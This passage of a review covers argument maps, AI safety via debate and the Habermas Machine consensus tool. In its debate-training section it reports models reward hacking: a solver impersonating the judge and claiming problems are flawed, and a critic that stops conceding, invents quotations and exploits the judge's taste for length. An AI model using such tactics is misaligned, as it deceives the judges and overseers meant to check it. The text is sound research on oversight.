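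The formula combines the supporting arguments into a total, *S* = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…, and does the same for the attacking arguments to get *A*. If the claim starts with a score of *v*, its final score is:

- *v* + (1 − *v*)(*S* − *A*) if the support is stronger
- *v* − *v*(*A* − *S*) if the attack is stronger.

A claim that scores above 0.5 counts as true. One example is the claim that Spain once banned the astronomer Kepler's works. The model gave the supporting argument, that the works were once controversial, a strength of 0.85 and the opposing argument 0.70, and the claim's final score was 0.75. The formula implies that the claim started at about 0.71, so the model's initial rating contributed far more to the final score than the arguments did. A user who thinks that being controversial is poor evidence of a ban can lower the 0.85 to 0.4, which reduces the claim's score to 0.49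 and changes the verdict to false.

The map and the scores determine the verdict, and anyone can change them and see how the verdict changes. This is an advantage over ordinary explanations, which may have little to do with how a model reached its answer. The method was about as accurate as asking the model directly, so the benefit is that people can inspect and correct it, though they still can't see why the model chose a score of 0.85.

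Other systems give the fixed rule a smaller role. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) improved fact-checking by estimating the credibility of conflicting pieces of evidence and using grounded semantics as the fixed rule for choosing which to keep. A language model reads the remaining evidence and makes the final judgement.

### How a map can take a side

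A mapmaker who wants a particular conclusion can get it without breaking the rules. In the high street debate, leaving out D was enough. Under the graded formula, repetition also works. A claim that starts at 0.5, with one supporting argument of strength 0.5 and one opposing argument of strength 0.7, ends at 0.40, which counts as false. If the mapmaker lists the same supporting point in three different wordings, each of strength 0.5, the support rises to 0.875 and the claim ends at 0.59, which counts as true. A careful reader could spot the duplicates on a small map, but probably not on a large one.

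A map can also be slanted without anyone intending it. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared human and AI contributions to debates from the *New York Times*. After a paragraph of rebuttal, people continued the rebuttal 21.2% of the time and language models 10.9%. The models moved on to a proposal 36.1% of the time, compared with 18.2% for people. The study covered essays rather than maps, but a model that followed the same pattern would produce maps with fewer replies to replies. The high street example shows how much one such reply can matter.

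There is little evidence yet on how accurately language models extract argument maps from existing texts. *CAF-Gen* (2026) concludes that a system of AI agents can reliably build formal argument structures from essays, but it tested only one model and checked only a sample by hand. Accuracy is also hard to define, because two careful readers may disagree about whether a sentence attacks a claim or qualifies it.

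Even an accurate map has to leave things out, because people struggle with large ones. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed ten people diagrams of an AI's reasoning, and the participants complained of too many boxes and too much text. One suggested three or four layers with three to five boxes in each. The researchers therefore limited the number of boxes, shortened each statement to a few words, and let users open the details. Shortening can change how strong a claim is, for example by turning "some shopkeepers fear losing customers" into "shops lose customers".

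Wang and colleagues then tested the maps on 204 people. On verbal reasoning questions, people with maps were better at judging when to trust the AI than people who read the same reasoning as text, especially on hard questions, but they found the maps more demanding and less satisfying. On visual questions, people with maps were worse at judging when to trust the AI, even though they found the maps more engaging and helpful.

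The benefit on verbal questions is encouraging, since political and factual disputes are mostly verbal. But the maps in this experiment showed an AI's reasoning about one question at a time, and nobody had slanted them on purpose. A reader can check whether the claims on a map fit together, but needs outside knowledge to notice a missing one. Letting people on both sides add claims would help, because those who dislike the conclusion have the strongest reason to look for missing objections.

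## Does debate between two persuasive models make a judge more accurate?

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides between them. Both models try to persuade the judge, and the method relies on each to expose the other's errors and raise the objections the other leaves out.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge unaided. The game works like this:

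1. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
4. One debater's win is the other's loss, so neither gains by helping its opponent.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. If so, honesty is the best way to win, and training models to persuade the judge will also train them to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

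Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge now has to decide only whether the passport would arrive in time, instead of comparing everything about the two destinations.

In theory, the same method can answer questions far beyond the judge's own ability. Suppose a debater claims that there are 78,499 prime numbers below one million, when there are really 78,498. The debater must also say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and the opponent points out which one. The debaters keep splitting the disputed half, and after about 20 splits they are arguing about whether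 a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

The 2018 experiment was much simpler. Debaters revealed a few pixels of a handwritten digit to a program that had to identify it. With six pixels, debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't invent any, whereas language models can invent evidence.

### Why a lone persuader gives the judge so little

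Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an assigned answer and the judge can often ask it questions. The assigned answer is right half the time. Suppose the consultant convinces 80% of judges whichever answer it defends. Then 80% of judges are right when it defends the right answer and 20% are right when it defends the wrong one, so overall accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Accuracy would still be 50% if the consultant convinced 95% of judges. In a debate, one side always defends the right answer, so if that side wins 65% of the time, accuracy is 65%.

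If a consultant convinces a share *t* of judges when it is right and a share *f* when it is wrong, the judges' accuracy is 50% + (*t* − *f*)/2. Accuracy therefore depends only on how much more convincing the consultant is when it is right, however persuasive it is overall. Debate also requires the correct side to be more convincing, since two equally convincing sides would each win half the time. Debate is meant to increase this advantage by having an opponent point out errors that the judge would have missed.

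### Early experiments with a hidden text

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science fiction stories. The debaters and consultants could read the story, but the judges could not. A tool marked which quotes came from the text. Debates and consultancies had the same 900-word limit, so any advantage for debate couldn't come from giving judges more to read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two possible answers.

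Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by having a second model pick the most convincing of up to 16 drafts, much the same method that Hackenburg and colleagues later used. This made AI judges more accurate when they heard two debaters argue opposing sides, but less accurate when they heard a single consultant argue one side, because the selection helped wrong consultants more than right ones.

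*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training models to debate against themselves raised judges' accuracy by 4 percentage points, even though the models were not told which answers were right. Training models to convince the judge without an opponent brought no such gain.

These results are encouraging but hard to generalise, because much of the benefit may have come from debaters showing judges passages from a text hidden from them. In 2024, Kenton and others tested debate on tasks with no hidden text, including maths, coding and logic, and found smaller gains over consultancy. According to a later summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate without hidden information offered little benefit over simply asking the judge, and it could lower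 accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

### Debates about contested claims

People often already have views on political and scientific disputes, unlike on questions about an unfamiliar story. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims, such as whether cloth masks work less well than surgical ones, before and after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. The models had relevant sources and had to cite them.

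Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after. Consultancy didn't help even though the consultants had a truth advantage. From the study's figures, about 84% of judges ended up agreeing with a consultant who was right, and 63% with one who was wrong. By the formula above, that gives an accuracy of about 60%, slightly lower than before the judges heard anything.

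The judges' starting beliefs explain why. In 140 sessions, a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who was right at first, and about half of those judges changed their minds. In only 83 sessions, a consultant argued for the right answer to a judge who was wrong at first, and three-quarters of those judges were corrected. A lone persuader can therefore be better at correcting people than at misleading them and still do no good overall, if most of its audience starts out right.

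Debate mainly protected people who were already right. Among those with mainstream beliefs, 8.6% of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller among sceptics and could have been due to chance. People's confidence was also more realistic after debates, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 after consultancies. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

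Carro and colleagues ran a larger study in 2026, with 507 people across five conditions. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Each participant chose between two specific statements, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

| Human judges | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Accuracy before and after debate |
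|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |

The starting figures in the top row come from separate judges who heard no arguments, but in the other rows the same people answered twice.

The 16-point gain in the bottom row probably makes debate look better than it is. That group happened to start well below 50%, so even guessing at random would have raised its score. A fairer comparison is between the final scores, 58% after debate and 49% after consultancy. With roughly 100 people per condition, that gap could be due to chance. The more convincing evidence is that debate outperformed consultancy in all three experiments, which used different models and subjects.

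People's confidence also helped predict whether they were right. In the debate conditions with a single judge or a group, people were right about 61% of the time overall, but 75% of the time when they reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100. They reported that much confidence in only 28% of judgements.

### Do models argue better for what they believe?

In most debate experiments, a "lie" is an answer the researchers know to be wrong, but the debater may not treat it as wrong. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, therefore first asked four models moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. They kept the 145 questions that the models answered consistently even after rewording, then had the models argue both for and against their own answers.

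The models won more often when defending their own views, with or without an opponent. This seems to support the idea that lying is harder, but the judge's own views could also explain it. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually picked the same side of a question whoever was arguing for it. If its views resembled those of the debaters, the debaters would have won more often with their own views even if they could argue both sides equally well.

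When GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it rated those that contradicted a model's own view as clearer and more relevant, so the losing arguments may have been well made. Models also tended to choose the side that the judge seemed likely to favor, based on a description of the judge, even when that side contradicted their own earlier answers. A debater that is free to choose its position may therefore choose the one it expects the judge to like.

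### When a critic helps an AI judge

Developers would like AI models to do most of the judging in training, but experiments with AI judges have had mixed results. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but made no clear difference to four other commercial models. The commercial models were often right before the debate, which left little room for improvement. Accuracy fell from 72% to 48% for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. Rahman and colleagues had more success with AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people, which were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for humans.

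Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated when debate helps, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. One model proposed a solution, and a critic was free to agree or disagree with it. Neither had to defend something it thought was false. In three of five model pairs, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, it made no difference.

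Debate succeeded only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. When the judge was gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, it had worked through the problem itself in 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed from consultancies, but in only 31% of those from debates. In debates, it tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs of models.

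Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals made no difference. This suggests a tool that would use less compute by having a second model check an answer once, then showing the user the answer and the critique. Such a critic most needs to find errors. It must also explain them clearly, but it doesn't need to be able to win a long argument, and it can report that the answer is right.

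### Training debaters without letting them fool the judge

These experiments mostly used models that had not been trained to debate. Training could make them more honest, which was the hope behind the 2018 proposal, or better at exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Exploiting the judge would be a form of reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing the task the score is meant to measure.

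In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested both possibilities. They trained a model on maths problems at the level of a demanding school competition. A smaller model acted as judge without seeing the right answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results. In the comparison condition, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate condition, a critic attacked the solution before the judge voted. The judge voted eight times, and the solver and critic received points in proportion to their share of the votes. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 points and the critic 0.25.

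Without a critic, the solver learned to win votes instead of solving problems, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. It added commentary impersonating the judge or an opponent to about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and to nearly all of them by 60%. It also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

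With a critic, the solver did not develop the same tricks, though it still skipped steps and occasionally called a problem flawed. Its best accuracy was 74.7%, slightly above the unopposed solver's 72.6% and below the 77.3% of a model trained directly on the right answers. Its accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which is more useful than the small gain because a developer with no answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

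The critic was less honest than the solver. The usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on the judge rejecting them, so by late in training it rarely conceded. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of problems. In early trials without a word limit, its criticisms became much longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting criticisms to 50 to 150 words. They think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

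Producing more text was a way to win, so the 150-word limit made the contest fairer. Similarly, in the experiments on human debaters, an AI lost its lead when it had to write briefly and slowly. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, so the limit can also stop an honest critic from making its case.

Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) on easier maths problems. Debate training made the solver more accurate but also taught the critic to mislead the judge with spurious objections. A dishonest critic may be acceptable if users only see the solutions, but a judge who learned to trust it would reject correct answers.

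Rebuttals help more when critics make false claims. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The critic began to invent quotations from the solution and to claim falsely that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, although the replies contained accusations and text in capital letters as well as mathematics. Elasky and colleagues probably saw no benefit from rebuttals because their critics had not been trained to win.

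In a further experiment, convincing a judge of the correct verdict proved harder than knowing it. A critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong, improved only slowly, even though a model trained only to classify the solutions learned to do so well.

### Arguments too complicated to refute

The prime-number debate works because the honest debater can always find the half that contains the error. In 2020, Beth Barnes described what happens when nobody can find it. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) explains this as the problem of obfuscated arguments.

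Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 100 steps, one of which is false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't tell which step is false. If it challenges a step at random, there is a 99% chance that the judge will find that step sound. The honest debater can still insist that there is a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a valid argument. Refuting the false argument is therefore harder than making it, because the judge can't tell these two situations apart.

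An earlier theoretical paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), deals with a different imbalance. It describes debates that the honest side can expect to win with limited computation, even against an opponent with far more. But the result covers only questions for which a suitable honest strategy exists, so it doesn't help a debater who has no practical way to find the flaw.

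In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a protocol called prover–estimator debate. As Guan and Hou describe it, the roles are no longer symmetrical:

1. The prover makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks the one whose probability it thinks is most wrong.
4. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one simple enough to check.
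5. The prover gains by showing that the estimator's probabilities were wrong, and the estimator gains by making them accurate.

The estimator no longer has to find the hidden flaw. In the 100-step argument, it can give every step a 99% chance of being true. If the prover then picks a sound step to check, the estimator was almost exactly right, and the prover gains very little.

This protection holds only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its steps don't greatly change the probability of its conclusion. The 100-step argument is far from stable. If its steps are independent and each has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 37%. If each has a 99.9% chance, it is 90%. The difference between 99% and 99.9% is far too small for most estimators to judge, but it determines whether the conclusion is probably false or probably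 true.

An honest prover therefore has to find a sturdier argument, for example one with several independent lines of evidence, so that a mistake in one doesn't defeat it. Some true claims may not have such an argument. A long mathematical proof can depend on every step, and a conclusion drawn from a complicated chain of financial records can depend on every link.

Guan and Hou made the first attempt to train language models with this protocol, using questions about long texts, but it failed. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative behaviour, and the researchers blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn in training. That may be right, but both roles used Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model that sometimes failed to state a valid probability. Experiments with much more capable models would be a fairer test.

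### What a trained debater does without an opponent

Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly for training, after which the model would answer without an opponent. The solver that Kenton and colleagues trained looks fairly safe to use this way, at least for maths, because it was more accurate than the unopposed solver and didn't learn to impersonate the judge.

But their solver and critic were the same model with different instructions, so anyone who controls the instructions can ask the finished system to play only the critic and to write more than 150 words. No solver would then answer its objections. Training has given the model practice in finding fault with correct answers and taught it not to concede, so that person could use it to attack accurate journalism or sound research.

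In experiments by Khan and colleagues, the same method for choosing persuasive arguments made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. A developer who builds a better argument selector for debates can therefore also make a lone persuader more misleading. Consultancy experiments understate the possible harm because they assign the consultant the right answer half the time. If a consultant convinces 80% of judges whichever answer it defends, 50% of judges will be right in such an experiment, but only 20% will be right if its operator uses it only for falsehoods.

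Researchers could measure how much debate training adds to this danger by having the same model argue alone for right and wrong answers, before and after training. Debate would have produced a safer persuader if the model became more convincing only when it was right, but just a stronger one if it improved equally on both sides. Kenton and colleagues did not run this test. Their solver's improvement at maths doesn't show which of these happened, since the same training can make a model better at both finding answers and defending bad ones.

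Keeping an opposing debater in the finished product would help, but only if that debater is good enough. Khan and colleagues measured accuracy in debates between copies of the same model. A company that ran both debaters could give its preferred side a strong model and the other side a weak one, and the debate would still look fair to users. Letting users choose the opposing model from a different company would make this much harder.

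## Is a consensus statement optimised for endorsement a form of persuasion?

A consensus-finder has to produce one text that people on every side of a question will accept, whereas in a debate two models compete to convince a judge. The best-known consensus-finder is the Habermas Machine, a deliberation tool that Google DeepMind tested on 5,734 people in the UK. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. The tool searches for the wording that members of a group are most likely to endorse, which sounds a lot like persuasion.

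### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

Groups usually had five members, who never spoke to each other. A discussion of one question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each member privately writes an opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16. The average opinion was 65 words long.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 possible group statements.
3. A second model, the personalised reward model, predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
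4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats the process to produce several winning statements.
5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's favourite.
6. Each member privately criticises the favourite.
7. The system writes revised statements that take the criticisms into account, and the members rank those too.
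8. The members choose between the first favourite and the revised one.

An ordinary reward model predicts what people in general prefer. A personalised reward model also takes a group member's opinion as input, so it can give the same draft a high score for one member and a low score for another. DeepMind trained the personalised model on rankings by earlier participants.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the predicted vote in steps 3 and 4 contributed most to endorsement, and that the small, specially trained model that made the predictions did better than a much larger general model given only instructions.

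### How the voting rule changes the winner

Suppose Asha, Ben and Carol are discussing the voting age. Asha and Ben want to lower it, while Carol worries that 16-year-olds know too little about politics. The system has three drafts and predicts how strongly each person would agree with them, from 1 to 7:

| Draft | Asha | Ben | Carol | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower it now for all elections | 7 | 7 | 1 | 5.0 | 1 |
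| Lower it once schools teach politics | 6 | 3 | 7 | 5.3 | 3 |
| Try it in local elections first | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.3 | 4 |

Each draft wins under a different rule. Waiting for schools to teach politics has the highest average. The local trial is best for whoever likes the result least. Lowering the age now wins a majority vote against either alternative, because Asha and Ben both prefer it.

The Habermas Machine would choose to lower the age now. It uses the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs and picks any draft that beats all the others. If the majorities form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method compares their strength. Near-copies of a draft don't split its vote, which is useful when one model has written all 16.

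Rankings also make exaggeration less rewarding. If the system picked the draft with the highest average score and Ben's score for the schools draft fell from 3 to 1, that draft's average would drop to 4.7 and Ben's favourite would win. His ranking would stay the same, so the Schulze result would too. But rankings don't show how much Carol dislikes the winner, so she would have to make that known through her criticism.

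The choice of rule may matter less in practice than in this example. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) tested several rules on a predecessor of the machine and found no reliable difference in average agreement or in the agreement of the least satisfied member, perhaps because the drafts already took account of both majority and minority views.

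### Results with human mediators, divided groups and minorities

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators had some training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%, a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators. The machine wrote longer statements (126 words against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers accounted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

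The criticisms improved the statements. Members preferred the revised favourite to the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. The researchers ran a separate experiment to test whether this was only because members had put more work into the revised one. Everyone wrote criticisms, but the machine used them for only some of the revised statements. Members ranked the statements that used the criticisms higher than those that didn't.

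Groups also became less divided. Before and after the discussions, members said how far they agreed with a position such as "taxes are too high". The gap between the percentage of members on the larger side and the percentage on the smaller side grew by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, one person switching from the minority to the majority widens the gap by 40 points, so the average change is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share with unanimous views rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

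A consensus statement can give a minority's views extra weight while the minority itself shrinks. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and an analysis of the texts' meaning gave their opinions a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Yet group members moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20 to 26%.

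### The case that this is persuasion

The Habermas Machine persuades in the ordinary sense of the word. People's positions moved after they read its statements, and the component that predicts their reactions contributed most to winning their endorsement. Hackenburg and colleagues made chatbots more persuasive in much the same way, by using a reward model to choose among drafts.

A sponsor could use the same predictor to promote its own position. A company that wants residents to accept a new car park could have a model write 16 statements supporting it, use the residents' submitted opinions to predict how they would rank the statements, and publish the one predicted to rank highest. That statement might mention residents' worries about traffic and lost trees before concluding that the car park should go ahead. Residents could still criticise it, but every revision would reach the same conclusion.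 Bakker and colleagues warned in 2022 that a system able to persuade people could learn to present arguments manipulatively.

The machine can also influence the outcome without a sponsor. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) argue that systems like this one can let the language model control the agenda. Members vote only on statements the model has written, and nobody can see why it stressed some parts of their opinions over others. Blair and Larson instead represent each member with a language model and use all of these models to guide the writing of each piece of the statement. In tests that used the members' models in place of real people, this method suited the worst-off member better than the Habermas Machine did.

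However, predicting endorsement is different from predicting a change of mind. Someone who already wants lower taxes will endorse a statement that taxes should fall without being persuaded of anything. The reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained would not reward that exchange, because it scored conversations by how far opinions moved. The car park company would learn which version of its position residents find easiest to accept, but not which version would turn opponents into supporters. That would still be useful if the company only needs to avoid protests.

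### The case that it represents people's views

Defenders of the machine can reply that its content comes from the members, that members can criticise and reject what it writes, and that nobody gives it a target opinion. Each of these claims has some support.

Bakker and colleagues tested whether the statements' content depends on the members' opinions by secretly leaving some of those opinions out. The members left out agreed with the resulting statements 0.47 points less than the others did on a seven-point scale, but rated the statements' quality about the same. Leaving people out should have made no difference if the system had only written appealing prose that anyone would accept. The drop was fairly small, possibly because other members had made similar points.

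Members have less power to reject statements. They can rate every statement low, but the process always produces a winner, and they can't propose their own. Two other projects give participants more say. In *Habermolt* (2026), AI agents representing the participants can write candidate statements if they judge that an important position is missing. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a process for Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that used AI to help write joint statements and ended with all participants voting on each one. Organisers counted the votes without AI, so anyone could see how much support each statement had on each side.

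Opinions moved systematically, even though nobody set a target opinion. In 2023, DeepMind ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, and every group discussed the same nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39% to 51%, and for encouraging national pride from 42% to 57%. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

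Separate groups might move in the same direction because one side has better arguments or because the model favours that side. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved further towards a position when more of their statements leaned that way, and found no clear relationship. This makes a strong bias less likely. But they checked only which side of the group's middle opinion each statement fell on, and a statement in the middle can still give one side the better arguments. Every group in the assembly also used the machine, so there was no comparison group that discussed the same questions without it.

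### How to tell whether a statement represents views or changes them

Tessler and colleagues had 372 people read and rate one another's opinions without seeing a group statement, and their groups became no less divided. The group statements therefore seem to reduce division in a way that reading other people's opinions alone does not. But these participants also skipped the criticism stage, and writing criticisms may have made those who did it think harder. The effect doesn't seem to be specific to AI, since views converged in a similar way when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's.

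Participants' own reports suggest that the statements both represent views and change them. In 30% of discussions, people said their view had moved closer to the group's, and in 60% they said it had not changed. In 67%, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than what they had first written. The last two figures must overlap, so in at least 27% of cases people reported no change of view and still preferred the group's statement to their own. The machine's statement may have expressed their view better than they had managed to in five minutes, or they may have changed their minds without noticing.

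Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes a better test, which is to write the statement again without one person's contribution and see which clauses change. If nothing changes when Carol's opinion is removed, the statement may still happen to suit her, but it doesn't depend on what she wrote.

Researchers could also show a finished statement to people who hold the same range of views as the group but took no part in the discussion. If these people accept it about as readily as the participants did, and their positions stay the same, the statement probably expresses common ground that already existed. If only the participants accept it, the process has probably changed their views.

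The most revealing test would be to add to every draft a position that no member holds and measure how far endorsement falls. The less it falls, the more easily a sponsor with a skilled writer could get a group to endorse such a position, and the less protection members' approval offers. The DeepMind experiments show that the machine can find statements people endorse, but they did not include this test, so they don't show how easily someone could misuse it.

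### Does vagueness win endorsement?

A statement could also win support by being too vague to disagree with. Almost everyone can accept that "young people should have a say in their future", whatever they think about the voting age. If this worked, a system optimised for endorsement would learn to write platitudes, which would neither represent people's views nor change them.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested this by measuring how much readers disagree about what a statement means in practice. They asked readers whether the statement would allow each of a set of specific cases. If a share *x* of readers say yes, the disagreement on that case is 4*x*(1 − *x*), which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer, 0.36 when 90% say yes and 1 when readers split evenly. A statement's vagueness is the average disagreement across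 all the cases. To score large numbers of statements, they had language models invent the cases and answer in place of the readers.

The researchers first applied the measure of vagueness to four discussions on Polis, which maps opinions from people's votes. Vaguer comments did not reliably win more support across the two opposing groups in any of them. The researchers then looked at the Habermas Machine's statements for groups that had started out divided. As statements became vaguer, fewer people strongly agreed and more were neutral or only slightly agreed, while the amount of disagreement hardly changed.

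These results are reassuring but tentative. Nobody varied the vagueness of a statement while keeping everything else the same, so other differences between the statements could explain the results. The simulated readers' scores also matched real people's only moderately well (a rank correlation of 0.48), and the researchers checked this only on university speech policies. One of the researchers, Michiel Bakker, also helped to build the Habermas Machine.

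Vagueness may be more of a problem in large groups, because a specific proposal can offend more people. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues accept that seeking endorsement from a large group could produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements ten at a time until one remains. People could inspect the statements at every stage. But a view held by one person at each table might disappear in the first round, even though 100 people hold it.

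### Objections from deliberative theory

Some critics think agreement is the wrong goal. Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* raises concerns about what kind of agreement the machine produces, whether it includes everyone's moral views, and what idea of rationality is built into it. As Zaghouani summarises the argument, Habermas never said that organisers should steer a discussion towards consensus. For Habermas, consensus is a precondition of proper discussion, roughly in the sense that people who argue sincerely have to suppose that good reasons could bring them to agree. A machine that searches for agreement turns this assumption into a target, and people may lose some of their freedom to work out for themselves whether they agree.

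Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the machine overvalues agreement and confines participation to a private space. The machine also breaks deliberation into separate tasks, leaving people only to write opinions and rate them. In a face-to-face discussion, Asha could ask Carol why she distrusts 16-year-olds, and Carol might be a teacher with a good answer. With the machine, Asha reads only a statement that combines Carol's view with everyone else's.

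In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra points out that the experiments did not measure whether participants came to respect or understand one another better. The machine may therefore have produced a compromise in wording that left the underlying conflict unchanged. Sætra also worries that people will examine a statement less critically if they assume machines are neutral.

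Tessler and colleagues first presented their 2026 paper in April 2025, before Volpe's and Palomo Hernández's critiques appeared, so it does not reply to them directly. But it does deal with many of the same objections:

- **Agreement:** Common ground means what people accept for the purposes of a discussion, which they need not personally believe. A good statement can say that the group agrees on one thing and disagrees on another, and the members can then vote or negotiate.
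- **Private participation:** People may be more honest when nobody is judging them. The paper accepts that private mediation does little to build trust and empathy, and says that researchers still need to find out how much this matters for reaching good proposals that people go on to accept.
- **The role of people:** The machine's statements are proposals for people to criticise, revise or reject, and should not become binding policy on their own. A human mediator could also use them as first drafts.
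- **Pressure:** In surveys after the discussions, participants said they had influenced the outcome most of the time and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

The answer about agreement is the most important, but it describes how people could use the machine more than how DeepMind trained it. The reward model learned from rankings of how much people agreed with statements, so it will favour an honest account of a disagreement over a compromise only if members prefer that account. Developers who wanted the machine to report disagreements would have to reward it for doing so.

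The surveys are also weak evidence against persuasion, because people can change their minds without feeling pushed. In the studies of persuasive chatbots, participants were bad at noticing even false claims.

### Several statements instead of one

A group with deep disagreements may not need a single statement. Generative social choice combines language models with the mathematics of voting to produce a short list of statements, each representing some of the participants. These statements can contradict one another. Polis can also show several viewpoints, but only through comments that people have already written.

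Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, describe a version in which the list has a word limit and every participant controls an equal share of the words. With ten people and 100 words, each person controls ten, so a 30-word statement needs three supporters. The process works like this:

1. A language model writes a statement that as many people as possible should rate highly.
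2. The system predicts each person's rating from what they have written.
3. If enough people would give it a high rating to pay for its words, the statement joins the list. The system then sets aside the supporters who paid for it, since they now have a statement that represents them.
4. If no statement has enough support, the system accepts slightly lower ratings and tries again.

If nine of the ten people hold one view and the tenth holds the opposite, a fair list gives 90 words to the first view and 10 to the second. One short statement for each side would mention everyone's view but make opinion look evenly divided.

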